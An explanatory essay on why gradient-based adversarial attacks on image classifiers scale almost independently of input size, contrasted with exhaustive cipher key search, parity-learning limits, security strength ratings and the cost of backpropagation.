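# Why gradient attacks on neural networks cost about the same however many inputs the network has

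## What an attacker searches for and how the cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker slightly changes the pixel values of a photograph that a neural network labels correctly, and the network then labels it as something else. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input but not the trained model.

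An attacker has an enormous number of possible alterations to search, but this gives ordinary image networks almost no protection. An attacker who can compute how the model's error responds to each pixel usually finds a damaging change within a few thousand steps at most, whether the image is a thumbnail or a full-size photograph. Ciphers, by contrast, do rely on the number of possible keys for protection, since each bit added to a key doubles the work of trying them all.

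### The image, the loss and the budget

Image classifiers commonly take colour photographs 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. This count is the input dimension, d. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide the values by 255, which makes the image x a point in a d-dimensional box, with each coordinate between 0 and 1.

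A classifier assigns a label to every point in that box. The network computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and picks the class with the highest probability as the label. The loss, L(x, y), measures how bad the output is for an image x whose correct label is y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, which is 0.11 when that probability is 90 per cent and 4.6 when it is 1 per cent. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image.

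The change the attacker makes is called the perturbation, a list of d numbers written δ. Without a limit on δ the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could swap in a different photograph. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and the rule for measuring the size of δ is called a norm. Under the per-pixel maximum norm, no value may change by more than ε; a typical budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Under the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes must stay below ε. The same per-pixel change has a greater Euclidean length in a larger image. Moving every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 12.2 for the photograph and 1.7 for a 32 by 32 thumbnail. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

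The attacker then chooses δ to make L(x + δ, y) large while keeping δ within the budget and x + δ within the box. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) call this the fixed-budget form in *AttackBench*, a comparison of over a hundred attack programs. In the other common form, the attacker looks for the smallest δ that changes the label. A fixed-budget attacker does not need the highest loss the budget permits, since any allowed δ that changes the label is enough.

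What the attacker knows also matters. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the whole system, including its training data, though the architecture and weights are enough to compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and look at outputs.

### The size of the search

Suppose the attacker can only raise each value by a fixed amount, lower it by the same amount, or leave it unchanged. The photograph then has 3^150,528 possible perturbations, or about 10^71,820. A computer testing a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^36. If each value can instead change by any whole number of levels within a budget of 8/255, it has 17 options, and the count rises to about 10^185,217.

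Even much smaller enumerations can be too large to run. An early attack called JSMA scored every pair of values at each step to decide which two to change. For photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, which hold 268,203 values, Carlini and Wagner put the work of searching all the pairs at 2^36, or about 69 billion, per step, and they could not run the attack. The attacks they did run, both their own and earlier ones, took at most a few minutes per image.

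A search can be easy even when there are very many possibilities. A pack of cards has about 10^68 possible orders, but anyone can sort one in a few minutes, because comparing two cards shows which belongs first. The attacker needs a similar signal, one that shows when a perturbation that has not yet changed the label is closer to changing it than the last one was.

Damaging perturbations exist close to an image, but a random direction seldom leads to one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and found theirs with L-BFGS, a general-purpose routine for numerical optimisation. They also tested random noise. On one small network for handwritten digits, optimised perturbations with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors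 on the same network, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the optimised size, caused errors on 5 per cent of the digits.

### Following the slope

The attacker uses the gradient to decide which way to change each input value. The gradient is a list of d slopes, one for each value, that give the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. If a slope is positive, a small increase in the value raises the loss; if it is negative, a small decrease does. The attacker can therefore choose up or down for each of the 150,528 values independently, using only the sign of its slope, as long as the slopes stay roughly the same over the distance moved.

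A first-order method is a search that uses only the loss and its gradient at the points it visits. The attacker runs the model on the current image and computes the gradient, then moves each value a short way in the direction that raises the loss. If the move breaks the budget or leaves the box, the attacker brings the image back to the nearest permitted point. Then the attacker measures the slopes again from the new position, because they will have changed, and repeats until the label flips or patience runs out. As a formula, one step is

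x_new = Π(x_old + η g),

where g is the gradient, η sets the length of the step and Π stands for the return to the permitted region.

Optimisation theorists describe the same arrangement with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers queries about a function. *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026), a paper on the limits of such methods, uses an oracle that returns the function's value and gradient at each point the method submits. The method has no other information, so it can choose its next point by any rule that depends only on earlier queries and answers. Theorists call this a "black-box" model even though it supplies gradients, whereas in security an attacker with access to gradients is usually called "white-box". A white-box attacker has the entire function but uses very little of it when running a first-order method.

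### Three quantities

Calling an attack "expensive" can mean that each step takes a lot of computation, that the attack needs many steps, or that it needs a large perturbation.

One step takes one model evaluation (a run of the network on one input) and one backward pass, which computes the whole gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed for the evaluation. Cinà and colleagues count evaluations and backward passes separately. Some attacks use several of these runs per step, so counting only steps would make them look more efficient than they are.

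The number of steps varies widely with the method. When Carlini and Wagner compared ways of setting up their attack, they allowed 10,000 steps for each of 20 settings of an internal constant, although 1,000 were enough to come within 5 per cent of the best result in 92 per cent of cases. The Euclidean attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) generally came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini and Wagner's attack often took several hundred.

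The size of the perturbation needed depends on the network and the image, and a poor search will overestimate it. Carlini and Wagner tested attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour images. When the target was a randomly chosen wrong label, an attack with a single gradient step succeeded on 51 per cent of images, with an average per-pixel change of 0.029. Taking many small steps instead succeeded on every image, with an average change of 0.014.

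The results of their best attacks also depend heavily on the norm. The averages below are again for randomly chosen target labels, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Input dimension d | Per-pixel maximum needed | Euclidean length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.16 | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 3,072 | 0.013 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 268,203 | 0.006 | 0.96 |

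Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the per-pixel change halves while the Euclidean length nearly triples, so larger images look easier to attack in the first of these columns and harder in the second. Neither column isolates the effect of d, because the three networks differ in design, accuracy and number of classes, and Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing them directly.

### The claim

The claim about gradient attacks is that, when a damaging perturbation exists within the budget, the number of gradient computations a white-box attacker needs to find one hardly depends on d. Each computation can still take more arithmetic when the input is larger. The claim does not cover how large the perturbation must be.

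*Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, 2014) gives a bound on how many steps it takes to minimise a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl, so a downhill path cannot end in a false valley. If the search starts at the centre of a ball of radius R that contains the permitted region, and the gradient is never longer than G, then after t steps the function's value at the average of the points visited is within RG/√t of the minimum. Getting within a of the minimum value therefore takes about (RG/a)² gradient computations, and this formula does not include d, the number of inputs.

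The proof tracks the squared distance from the current point to the lowest one. At each step, the function exceeds its minimum by at most the drop in that squared distance divided by 2η, plus ηG²/2. The drops add up to at most R², because the squared distance is at most R² at the start. Setting η to R/(G√t) balances the two terms and gives the bound. The argument uses only distances and gradient lengths, regardless of the number of coordinates.

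The number of steps stays about the same however many inputs the network has, but ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many. Bubeck finds this disappointing compared with older methods that reach high precision quickly in low dimensions. An attacker doesn't need high precision, because the label changes once the loss is high enough.

Bubeck cautions that computing time still grows at least in proportion to d, because handling a gradient means handling d numbers, and that R and G may themselves depend on d. With a per-pixel budget of 8/255, for example, R is 1.7 for a 32 by 32 image and 12.2 for the 224 by 224 photograph, so if G stayed the same, the guarantee would require 49 times as many steps for the photograph. With a fixed Euclidean budget, R would not depend on d.

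A larger gap between the theorem and the attack is that a neural network's loss is neither convex nor concave. The attacker climbs the loss instead of descending it, which only changes a sign, but the climb can stall on a minor peak. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their own procedure would be exact for convex losses but is only approximate for networks. The theorem shows how a search can escape the curse of dimensionality, but experiments are needed to show whether searches against real networks do.

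The comparison by Cinà and colleagues gives some evidence that the same number of steps works about as well on larger images. They capped every attack at 2,000 evaluations and backward passes in total, about 1,000 ordinary steps, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose photographs at the usual 224 by 224 have 49 times as many values. They then scored each attack by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any attack had found. With perturbations measured by the per-pixel maximum, the best attack scored 97.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 99.2 per cent on ImageNet. However, the attacks that found the smallest perturbations all ran under the same cap, and a smaller perturbation that all of them missed would not affect the scores.

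Suppose the photograph grows to 448 by 448 pixels and the number of steps stays the same. The input dimension rises fourfold, to 602,112. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so each evaluation, and therefore the whole attack, takes about four times as much computation. The number of perturbations that move each input value up, down or not at all rises from 10^71,820 to about 10^287,280.

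## Searching for a cipher key, where every added bit doubles the work

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a symmetric cipher, the sender and the receiver share one key, a string of k ones and zeros. The method is normally public, so an attacker who intercepts a message lacks only those k bits. Like the attacker with the photograph, this attacker has a vast number of candidates to search, but a good cipher gives no sign that a guess is close.

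### Trying every key

In an exhaustive key search, the attacker takes an encrypted message whose contents are partly predictable, decrypts it with one key after another, and stops when the result makes sense. Each of the key's k bits can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^k possible keys. If the owner picked the key at random, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the attacker's list, so the attacker tries about half the keys on average, or 2^(k−1).

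Adding one bit turns every old key into two new ones, one ending in 0 and one in 1, so the number of possible keys doubles and so does the average search. Ten more bits multiply the work by 1,024, and twenty by about a million. The owner's work grows far more slowly. AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so about 40 per cent more work for the owner multiplies the attacker's search by 2^128.

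In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, ran such a search on DES, a cipher that the US government had made a federal standard in 1977. DES has a 56-bit key, so there are about 72 million billion possible keys. Officials had claimed that cracking a single message would take months and a multimillion-dollar network of computers. EFF's machine, described in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), had about 1,500 custom chips attached to an ordinary PC. The chips ran about 37,000 search units, each testing 2.5 million keys a second.

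The machine started work on a contest message at 9 a.m. on Monday 13 July and found the key 56 hours later. It had tested 17.9 million billion keys, at an average of 88.8 billion a second. EFF had budgeted $210,000 for the project and put the final cost at under $250,000.

EFF was lucky to find the key after searching 24.8 per cent of the key space. At the machine's final speed, trying every key would take nine days, so the average search would take four and a half, as EFF had designed for. Richard Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist, records that the volunteers who won the previous contest, in January 1998, had to try 88.4 per cent of the keys. Luck can change the search time by a modest factor, but key length has a much larger effect, as the times for the same machine at its final speed show.

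| Key length in bits | Number of keys | Average search on the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 4.5 days |
| 57 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 9 days |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3.2 years |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 207,000 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 5.8 × 10^19 years |

The last figure is about four billion times the age of the universe. A machine a trillion times as fast would still need 58 million years on average. The work can be divided among chips, so according to EFF twice the money buys twice the speed, but doubling the speed makes up for only one extra bit. In January 1999 EFF's machine ran alongside nearly 100,000 PCs connected over the internet. EFF's *Cracking DES* gives their combined speed as 245 billion keys a second, which means that adding the PCs made up for only about 1.4 bits.

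A 128-bit key has about 10^38 possible values, far fewer than the photograph's 10^71,820 perturbations. If safety depended only on the number of candidates, the photograph would be much safer than the key.

### Why a nearly right key does not help

Suppose a badly designed cipher let the attacker see how many bits of a guessed key were correct. The attacker could start with any 128-bit key, flip the first bit, and keep the change if the count went up. Repeating this for each remaining bit would reveal the whole key after at most 129 tests. A 129th bit would add one test instead of doubling the work. Cryptographers sometimes use the term "partial credit" for a signal that one wrong guess is closer to success than another.

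A good cipher gives an attacker no sign that a wrong key is nearly right. DES works on blocks of 64 bits. If the attacker decrypts a block with a wrong key, the result looks random, and about 32 of its 64 bits match the original message by chance, typically give or take four. This happens whether the key has 55 of its 56 bits right or only half of them, so testing a wrong key doesn't help the attacker choose which one to test next.

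EFF's machine tested keys without trying to rank them. Its search units first applied a quick test that nearly all wrong keys fail. According to Rambus, a chip company, the PC then ran a stricter test on the keys that passed. A wrong key that passed the first test did so by coincidence, and the keys near it were no more likely to be right than any others.

Designers get this effect by repeating simple steps. Each round of a cipher substitutes some small groups of bits for others, mixes the groups, and blends in part of the key. After one round, changing one key bit affects only a few output bits, so an attacker could trace the connection. After enough rounds, the same change flips each output bit about half the time.

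A cipher has no gradient with respect to its key, because each bit of the key must be either 0 or 1. An attacker can create one by rewriting the cipher as arithmetic that also accepts fractions. For example, ciphers make heavy use of exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The formula a + b − 2ab gives the same answers and also works for values between 0 and 1. But the resulting gradient is of little use. If the cipher combines n bits a_1, ..., a_n by exclusive-or, the slope of the result with respect to one of them is the product of (1 − 2a_j) over all the others. When every bit is at 0.5, meaning the attacker has no idea of its value, the slope is exactly zero. When every bit is at 0.25, each factor is one half, so for 128 bits the slope is 2^−127.

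Nobody has proved that DES or AES gives no sign when a guessed key is partly correct. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have looked for such a sign and failed to find a useful one.

### A theorem about parities

For one kind of problem, the gradient provably carries almost no information about the answer. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) studied neural networks learning a parity function. A secret subset of the d input bits determines each input's label, which is +1 if the number of ones in the subset is even and −1 if it is odd. The network has to find this subset from labelled examples, and there are 2^d possible subsets, as many as there are d-bit keys.

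Any two different subsets give the same label on exactly half of all inputs. This is because at least one bit belongs to only one of the subsets, and flipping that bit changes that subset's label but not the other's. Each input on which the labels agree can therefore be paired with one on which they disagree. So a guess that gets one member of the subset wrong predicts the labels no better than a coin toss.

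Training lowers a loss F_h(w), the average error of a network with weights w when the secret function is h. The gradient ∇F_h(w) can only guide the search if it differs from one secret function to another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured that difference by the average squared distance between ∇F_h(w) and the mean gradient over all the possible functions, and they proved that

average of ‖∇F_h(w) − mean gradient‖² ≤ G(w)²/2^d.

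Here G(w)² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. This limit does not depend on the secret.

The reason is easiest to see when the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then the average over inputs of (prediction minus label) times the output's gradient. The secret affects only the label, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is a correlation between h and the output's gradient. The 2^d parity functions are at right angles to each other, like the axes of a graph, so by a version of Pythagoras's theorem, their squared correlations with the output's gradient add up to at most G(w)². For a secret picked at random, the squared correlation is therefore at most G(w)²/2^d on average.

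Taking the square root shows that the informative part of the gradient has a typical length of at most G(w)/2^(d/2). This limit is G(w) divided by about 33,000 for 30 bits, and by 1.8 × 10^19 for 128 bits. At 128 bits, the informative part is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic on numbers the size of G(w). The bound holds for any network, so a deeper or wider one can get around it only by making G(w) enormous.

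Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d units, large enough to represent every parity function exactly. Its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d rose. At around d = 30, following the gradient did not lead to the right weights in a reasonable time, and the network did no better than chance.

Another of their experiments shows how much partial credit helps. Each example consisted of k small images of a line sloping up or down, and its label was the parity of the k slopes. One network was trained on that label alone, while the other was also told which way each line sloped. The first had 20,000 training steps and the second had 2,500, yet the first fell further behind as k grew, until it made no progress.

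This theorem is about learning and does not cover DES, AES or any other named cipher. It concerns slopes with respect to a network's weights, whereas someone attacking an image classifier follows slopes with respect to the input. It also requires the subset of bits to be random. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that networks can learn the parity of all d bits if the designer knows in advance that this is the task.

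Even for random parities, an uninformative gradient implies a failed search only under an extra assumption. The proof that the number of steps must grow exponentially assumes that each gradient has a tiny error, far smaller than the computer's precision. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that training on small batches of examples can learn parities in a reasonable time if the network's initial weights are set in a special way that does not depend on the secret subset.

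A much simpler method finds the subset without gradients. Each labelled example gives a linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Solving slightly more than d of these equations with school algebra usually recovers the subset, and the work grows roughly as d³. A parity function would make a very weak cipher even though gradient search fails on it, because a cipher has to resist every method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

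### When a shortcut exists

Each added key bit doubles the work of breaking a cipher only as long as exhaustive search is the fastest known attack. Cryptographers therefore rate algorithms by security strength. An algorithm has s bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2^s operations. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of the US guidance on keys, lists the strengths of the main algorithms.

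For AES the strength equals the key length. Triple-DES, which runs DES three times with three different keys, has 168 key bits but only 112 bits of strength. An attacker who has a message in both its original and scrambled forms can encrypt the original with each of the 2^56 possible first keys and store the results in a table. The attacker then decrypts the scrambled form with each of the 2^112 possible pairs of the other two keys, looking for a match in the table. The remaining 56 key bits make the table bigger but add little to the time.

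RSA is even further from the doubling rule. It is a public-key system: anyone can use the published key, but only the owner holds the private one. The public key contains a large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Factoring methods are much faster than trying every candidate, so RSA needs a far longer key than AES for the same strength.

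| Strength in bits | Symmetric cipher | RSA key length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Triple-DES | 2,048 |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3,072 |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7,680 |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15,360 |

Lengthening an RSA key from 2,048 to 3,072 bits adds 16 bits of strength for 1,024 bits of key, so doubling the attacker's work takes 64 more bits of key. One extra bit adds about 1 per cent to the work. Between 7,680 and 15,360 bits, each doubling takes 120 bits. These figures are for ordinary computers, and NIST warns that a quantum computer could break RSA with comparatively few resources. NIST also acknowledges in the draft that advances in factoring and related attacks have cast doubt on using a single number to compare such different algorithms.

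A strength rating can fall when someone finds structure that the designers missed. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher.

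HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found in practice, and the model found one. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this cut the expected number of operations needed to recover the private key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. If each operation took as long as one key test on EFF's machine, the attack would take three seconds instead of more than six years.

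The new attack still takes exponential time, and larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break. Anthropic says the attack halves the effective key size, so the designers would have to double the key length to restore the original security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026, the day after publication. No system in use relied on HAWK. SIKE, an earlier candidate in the same standards effort, was broken much more severely, by an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

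The model also improved an attack on a weakened AES-128 with 7 rounds instead of 10. At one stage, the previous best method had to guess one of 256 values. The model found a way to label intermediate results so that the labels are the same for all 256 values, which makes the guess unnecessary. Including the time to compute the labels, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, which saves between 7 and 10 bits of work. It still requires the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and it does not work on the full cipher.

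On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also said that neither the public nor the new US post-quantum standards face an immediate threat, but they plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how many bits of strength the affected algorithms have lost or whether the attacks still take exponential time.

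### What counts as broken

Cryptographers call a cipher broken long before anyone can read the messages it protects. In the 2018 conference talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, compared the success rates that researchers expect of attacks in cryptography, computer security and machine learning. Carlini reused the comparison in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* and added the point at which a defence in each field counts as broken.

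In Carlini's comparison, an attack on a cipher should succeed with probability 2^−128, and the cipher is broken if the probability reaches 2^−127. An attack on a computer system should succeed with probability 2^−32, or about one in four billion, and the system is broken at 2^−20, or about one in a million. An attack on a machine-learning model should succeed half the time, and the model is broken when the attack always works.

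The 1998 machine would still need 29 billion billion years on average to break a cipher that had lost one bit in this way. Cryptographers object to the loss because the attacker must have found some structure in the cipher that further work may exploit better. The figures are round numbers for an audience, and they measure different things. The cipher's figure is the chance that one guess is the key, while the model's is closer to the share of inputs on which a complete attack succeeds.

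Evans also reported that Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack, when aimed at the label the network considered least likely, took an average of 566 steps on MNIST's handwritten digits and 82 on CIFAR-10's colour images. CIFAR-10 images have 2,288 more input values, but the networks and perturbation budgets also differed, so these averages are not evidence that larger inputs need fewer steps. Adding 2,288 bits to a cipher key would multiply the work of an exhaustive search by about 10^689.

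## Computing one gradient for every input at once

Each step of a gradient attack on the 224 by 224 photograph needs 150,528 slopes. Measuring them one at a time would take a great deal of computation for large images. The backward pass, also called backpropagation, computes all of them together, usually with as much computation as two or three runs of the network.

### Nudging each value separately

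The obvious way to measure a slope is to change one value a little and see how much the loss changes. If the attacker raises value number i by a small amount h and leaves the others alone, the slope is approximately

(L(x + h e_i) − L(x)) / h,

where e_i is a list with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. This method, known as finite differences, takes one run on the original image and one more for each value, or d + 1 model evaluations. The photograph needs 150,529. If each run takes a hundredth of a second, one gradient takes 25 minutes, and an attack of 1,000 steps takes 17 days.

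Doubling the photograph's width and height makes one gradient take about 16 times as long to compute, because there are four times as many values to nudge and each run of the network takes about four times as long.

The slopes are also inexact. The loss is curved, so a large h gives the average slope over a stretch instead of the slope at the point. With a small h, the computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and rounding can erase the difference. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a nudge that raises a loss of 2 by less than a ten-millionth leaves the stored number unchanged. Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues (2024) call the choice of h a "stepsize dilemma" in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations*. According to *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015), these errors matter less for neural networks than the amount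 of computation, because networks tolerate imprecise slopes fairly well.

### The backward pass on a small product

Most of the work in those 150,529 runs is repetition. A standard example, which Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, trace to the computer scientist Bert Speelpenning, is the product of n numbers. Take four of them, x1 = 2, x2 = 3, x3 = 4 and x4 = 5. The computer finds their product f with three multiplications and keeps the intermediate results:

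a = x1 · x2 = 6, b = a · x3 = 24, f = b · x4 = 120.

The backward pass starts from f and works towards the inputs, finding the slope of f with respect to each number on the way. The slope of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the slope of f with respect to b is 5, the value of x4. Raising a by one raises b by 4, and raising b by one raises f by 5, so the slope of f with respect to a is 5 × 4 = 20.

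| Multiplication, last one first | Slope for the first factor | Slope for the second factor |
|---|---|---|
| f = b · x4 | b: 5 | x4: 24 |
| b = a · x3 | a: 5 × 4 = 20 | x3: 5 × 6 = 30 |
| a = x1 · x2 | x1: 20 × 3 = 60 | x2: 20 × 2 = 40 |

The four slopes are 60, 40, 30 and 24. As a check, raising x1 from 2 to 3 raises the product from 120 to 180, a change of 60.

For n numbers, the forward run takes n − 1 multiplications, and the backward pass takes at most two for each of those. Computing each slope separately, by multiplying together all the other numbers, takes n(n − 2) in total. The difference is trivial for four numbers, but for 150,528 the separate calculations take 22.7 billion multiplications, while the backward pass takes at most about 301,000. The backward pass saves work by reusing results, such as the 20, which it computes once and uses for both x1 and x2.

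In most programs, some numbers feed into several later operations, and the backward pass then adds up their effects. Baydin and colleagues use the function ln(x1) + x1·x2 − sin(x2) at x1 = 2 and x2 = 5. Here x1 acts through the logarithm, with slope 0.5, and through the product, with slope 5, so its total slope is 5.5. The general rule is

s_j = sum of s_i × (slope of v_i with respect to v_j),

where s_j is the slope of the final result with respect to the number v_j, and the sum covers every v_i that the program computed directly from v_j.

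In a diagram of the computation, a link runs from each number to every number computed directly from it, and each link contributes one term to one of these sums. Because the pass runs backwards, s_i is already complete when the rule uses it, so the computer needs to process each link only once. Adding up the effect of every route from an input to the loss would give the same answer, but the number of routes can be enormous. In a network with ten fully connected layers of 1,000 units, an input that feeds every unit in the first layer has 10^30 routes to the loss, while there are only nine million links between the layers.

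A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a table of weights. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) shows that the backward pass multiplies by the same table with its rows and columns swapped, which takes about as much arithmetic. Training also needs the slopes with respect to the weights, but an attacker can skip them. The same backward pass produces the slopes with respect to the input, which training usually doesn't use, so an attacker can run standard training software almost unchanged.

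### How much the whole gradient can cost

The same reduction in work is possible for many functions besides products. Suppose a program computes a single number f from d inputs in T elementary operations, taken from a fixed list such as addition, multiplication, division, exponentials and logarithms. Each operation must take a limited number of arguments, and finding its slopes must take only a few more operations. Gasnikov and colleagues state a theorem that a computer can then find f and its entire gradient in at most C × T operations, where C depends on the list of operations but not on f, d or how the operations are connected.

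The proof works by counting links. Each operation has a limited number of arguments, so the number of links is at most a fixed multiple of T, and the backward pass does a fixed amount of work on each link. The guarantee fails if one of the "elementary" operations calls an outside program whose own slopes take a lot of computation to find.

Each backward pass computes the gradient of a single output, so a function with m outputs needs m passes. Finding the gradients of all 1,000 class scores of an ImageNet classifier would take 1,000 passes, but an attacker needs only one because the loss combines the scores into a single number.

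Published values of C differ, mainly because researchers count different operations. In *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) count every arithmetic operation and get 5. A multiplication takes five operations in total, one in the forward run and four in the backward pass, where each of its two factors needs one multiplication and one addition to a running total. A logarithm takes four and an exponential three, so multiplication is among the operations that set the limit of 5.

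Bolte and colleagues credit the figure of 5 to a 1983 paper by Walter Baur and Volker Strassen, as do Blondel and Roulet. Gasnikov and colleagues quote 3 from the same paper, but that figure counts only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a fixed constant. Additions are then not counted, and a multiplication takes one operation forward and two backward, as in the product of four numbers. Baydin and colleagues, citing a textbook, put the constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. For a fully connected layer with fixed weights, it is about 2, because the forward and backward passes take the same amount of arithmetic.

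Even at 5, the photograph's gradient costs no more than five evaluations, instead of 150,529.

Baydin and colleagues also timed the methods on a formula for the free energy of a mixed fluid, a common benchmark for computing gradients. They included forward mode, which applies the same rules from the inputs towards the result and gives exact slopes, but for only one input per pass. The table gives the time needed to compute the whole gradient as a multiple of the time needed to evaluate the formula.

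| Number of inputs | Finite differences | Forward mode | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 22 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 28.6 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

The formula took 174 times as long to evaluate with 50 inputs as with one, so the gradient also took far longer to compute, but the ratio of gradient time to evaluation time stayed level.

### Repeated discovery

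Several groups found the backward pass independently. Baydin and colleagues report that histories often credit Seppo Linnainmaa with the first published description, in 1970. In 1980 Speelpenning produced the first software that could automatically derive the backward pass of an ordinary program. Sapienza and colleagues credit Philip Wolfe with observing in 1982 that the computation needed for a gradient is at most a constant multiple of that needed for its function, however many inputs the function has.

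Baur and Strassen proved a version of this result for rational functions, which use only the four arithmetic operations. K. V. Kim, Yurii Nesterov and B. V. Cherkassky established it for general programs in the Soviet Union in 1984.

Neural-network researchers reinvented the method more than once before David Rumelhart and colleagues made it famous as backpropagation in 1986. Griewank (1989), in *On Automatic Differentiation*, presented it as a cheap and accurate tool for scientific computing in general. The question of priority remained tangled enough for an essay by Griewank (2012), *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*

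### What each computation reveals

Gasnikov and colleagues use the theorem to explain why first-order methods dominate problems with many variables. If evaluating a function of d variables takes T operations, computing all d numbers in its gradient takes only a small multiple of T. For the photograph, the attacker gets 150,528 numbers with at most five times the work of one evaluation, which is at least 30,000 times less work per number.

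Unlike the gradient, the full table of second derivatives takes much more work to compute as the number of inputs grows. Second derivatives measure how each slope changes as each input changes, so the table has d² entries, or 22.7 billion for the photograph. Storing it as 32-bit numbers would take about 91 gigabytes. Standard methods need on the order of d × T operations to fill it in, roughly the work of computing 150,528 gradients. The work per entry is no greater than for a gradient, but there are d times as many entries. An attacker can still find how the slopes change along one chosen direction with only a few evaluations' worth of work.

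The theorem limits how much computation a gradient takes, but it doesn't guarantee that following the gradient will help. For the exclusive-or of 128 key bits, the backward pass finds all 128 slopes in about 400 multiplications, but the slopes can be as small as 2^−127, as in the cipher example.

### Memory, unknown programs and kinks

The backward pass gains its speed by using more memory. In the product of four numbers, it needed the intermediate values 6 and 24 from the forward run. A plain evaluation can discard such values once it has used them, but the backward pass has to store or recompute them. In the standard form, memory use therefore grows in proportion to the length of the computation. Gasnikov and colleagues call this memory use the bottleneck in training large networks.

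Programmers can reduce the memory needed with checkpointing, which stores only some of the values and recomputes the rest. In a network of 100 equal layers, for example, the computer can keep the output of every tenth layer. During the backward pass it reruns the network ten layers at a time, so it never holds more than about 20 layers' worth of values. This adds roughly one extra forward run. An attacker working on a single image needs less memory than someone training on large batches, though the amount still rises with image size.

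The method also requires access to the program that computes the function. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that when a function's value comes from a physical measurement or someone else's software, there is no chain of operations to run backwards. An attacker who can see only a model's outputs is in this position and must do far more work to estimate the gradient.

A subtler problem is that the backward pass can give the wrong slope at a kink, where a function's slope changes abruptly. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, but it has no slope at exactly zero, where software generally uses 0. As a result, the backward pass gives a slope of 0 at t = 0 for ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), even though this function always equals t and so has a slope of 1 everywhere.

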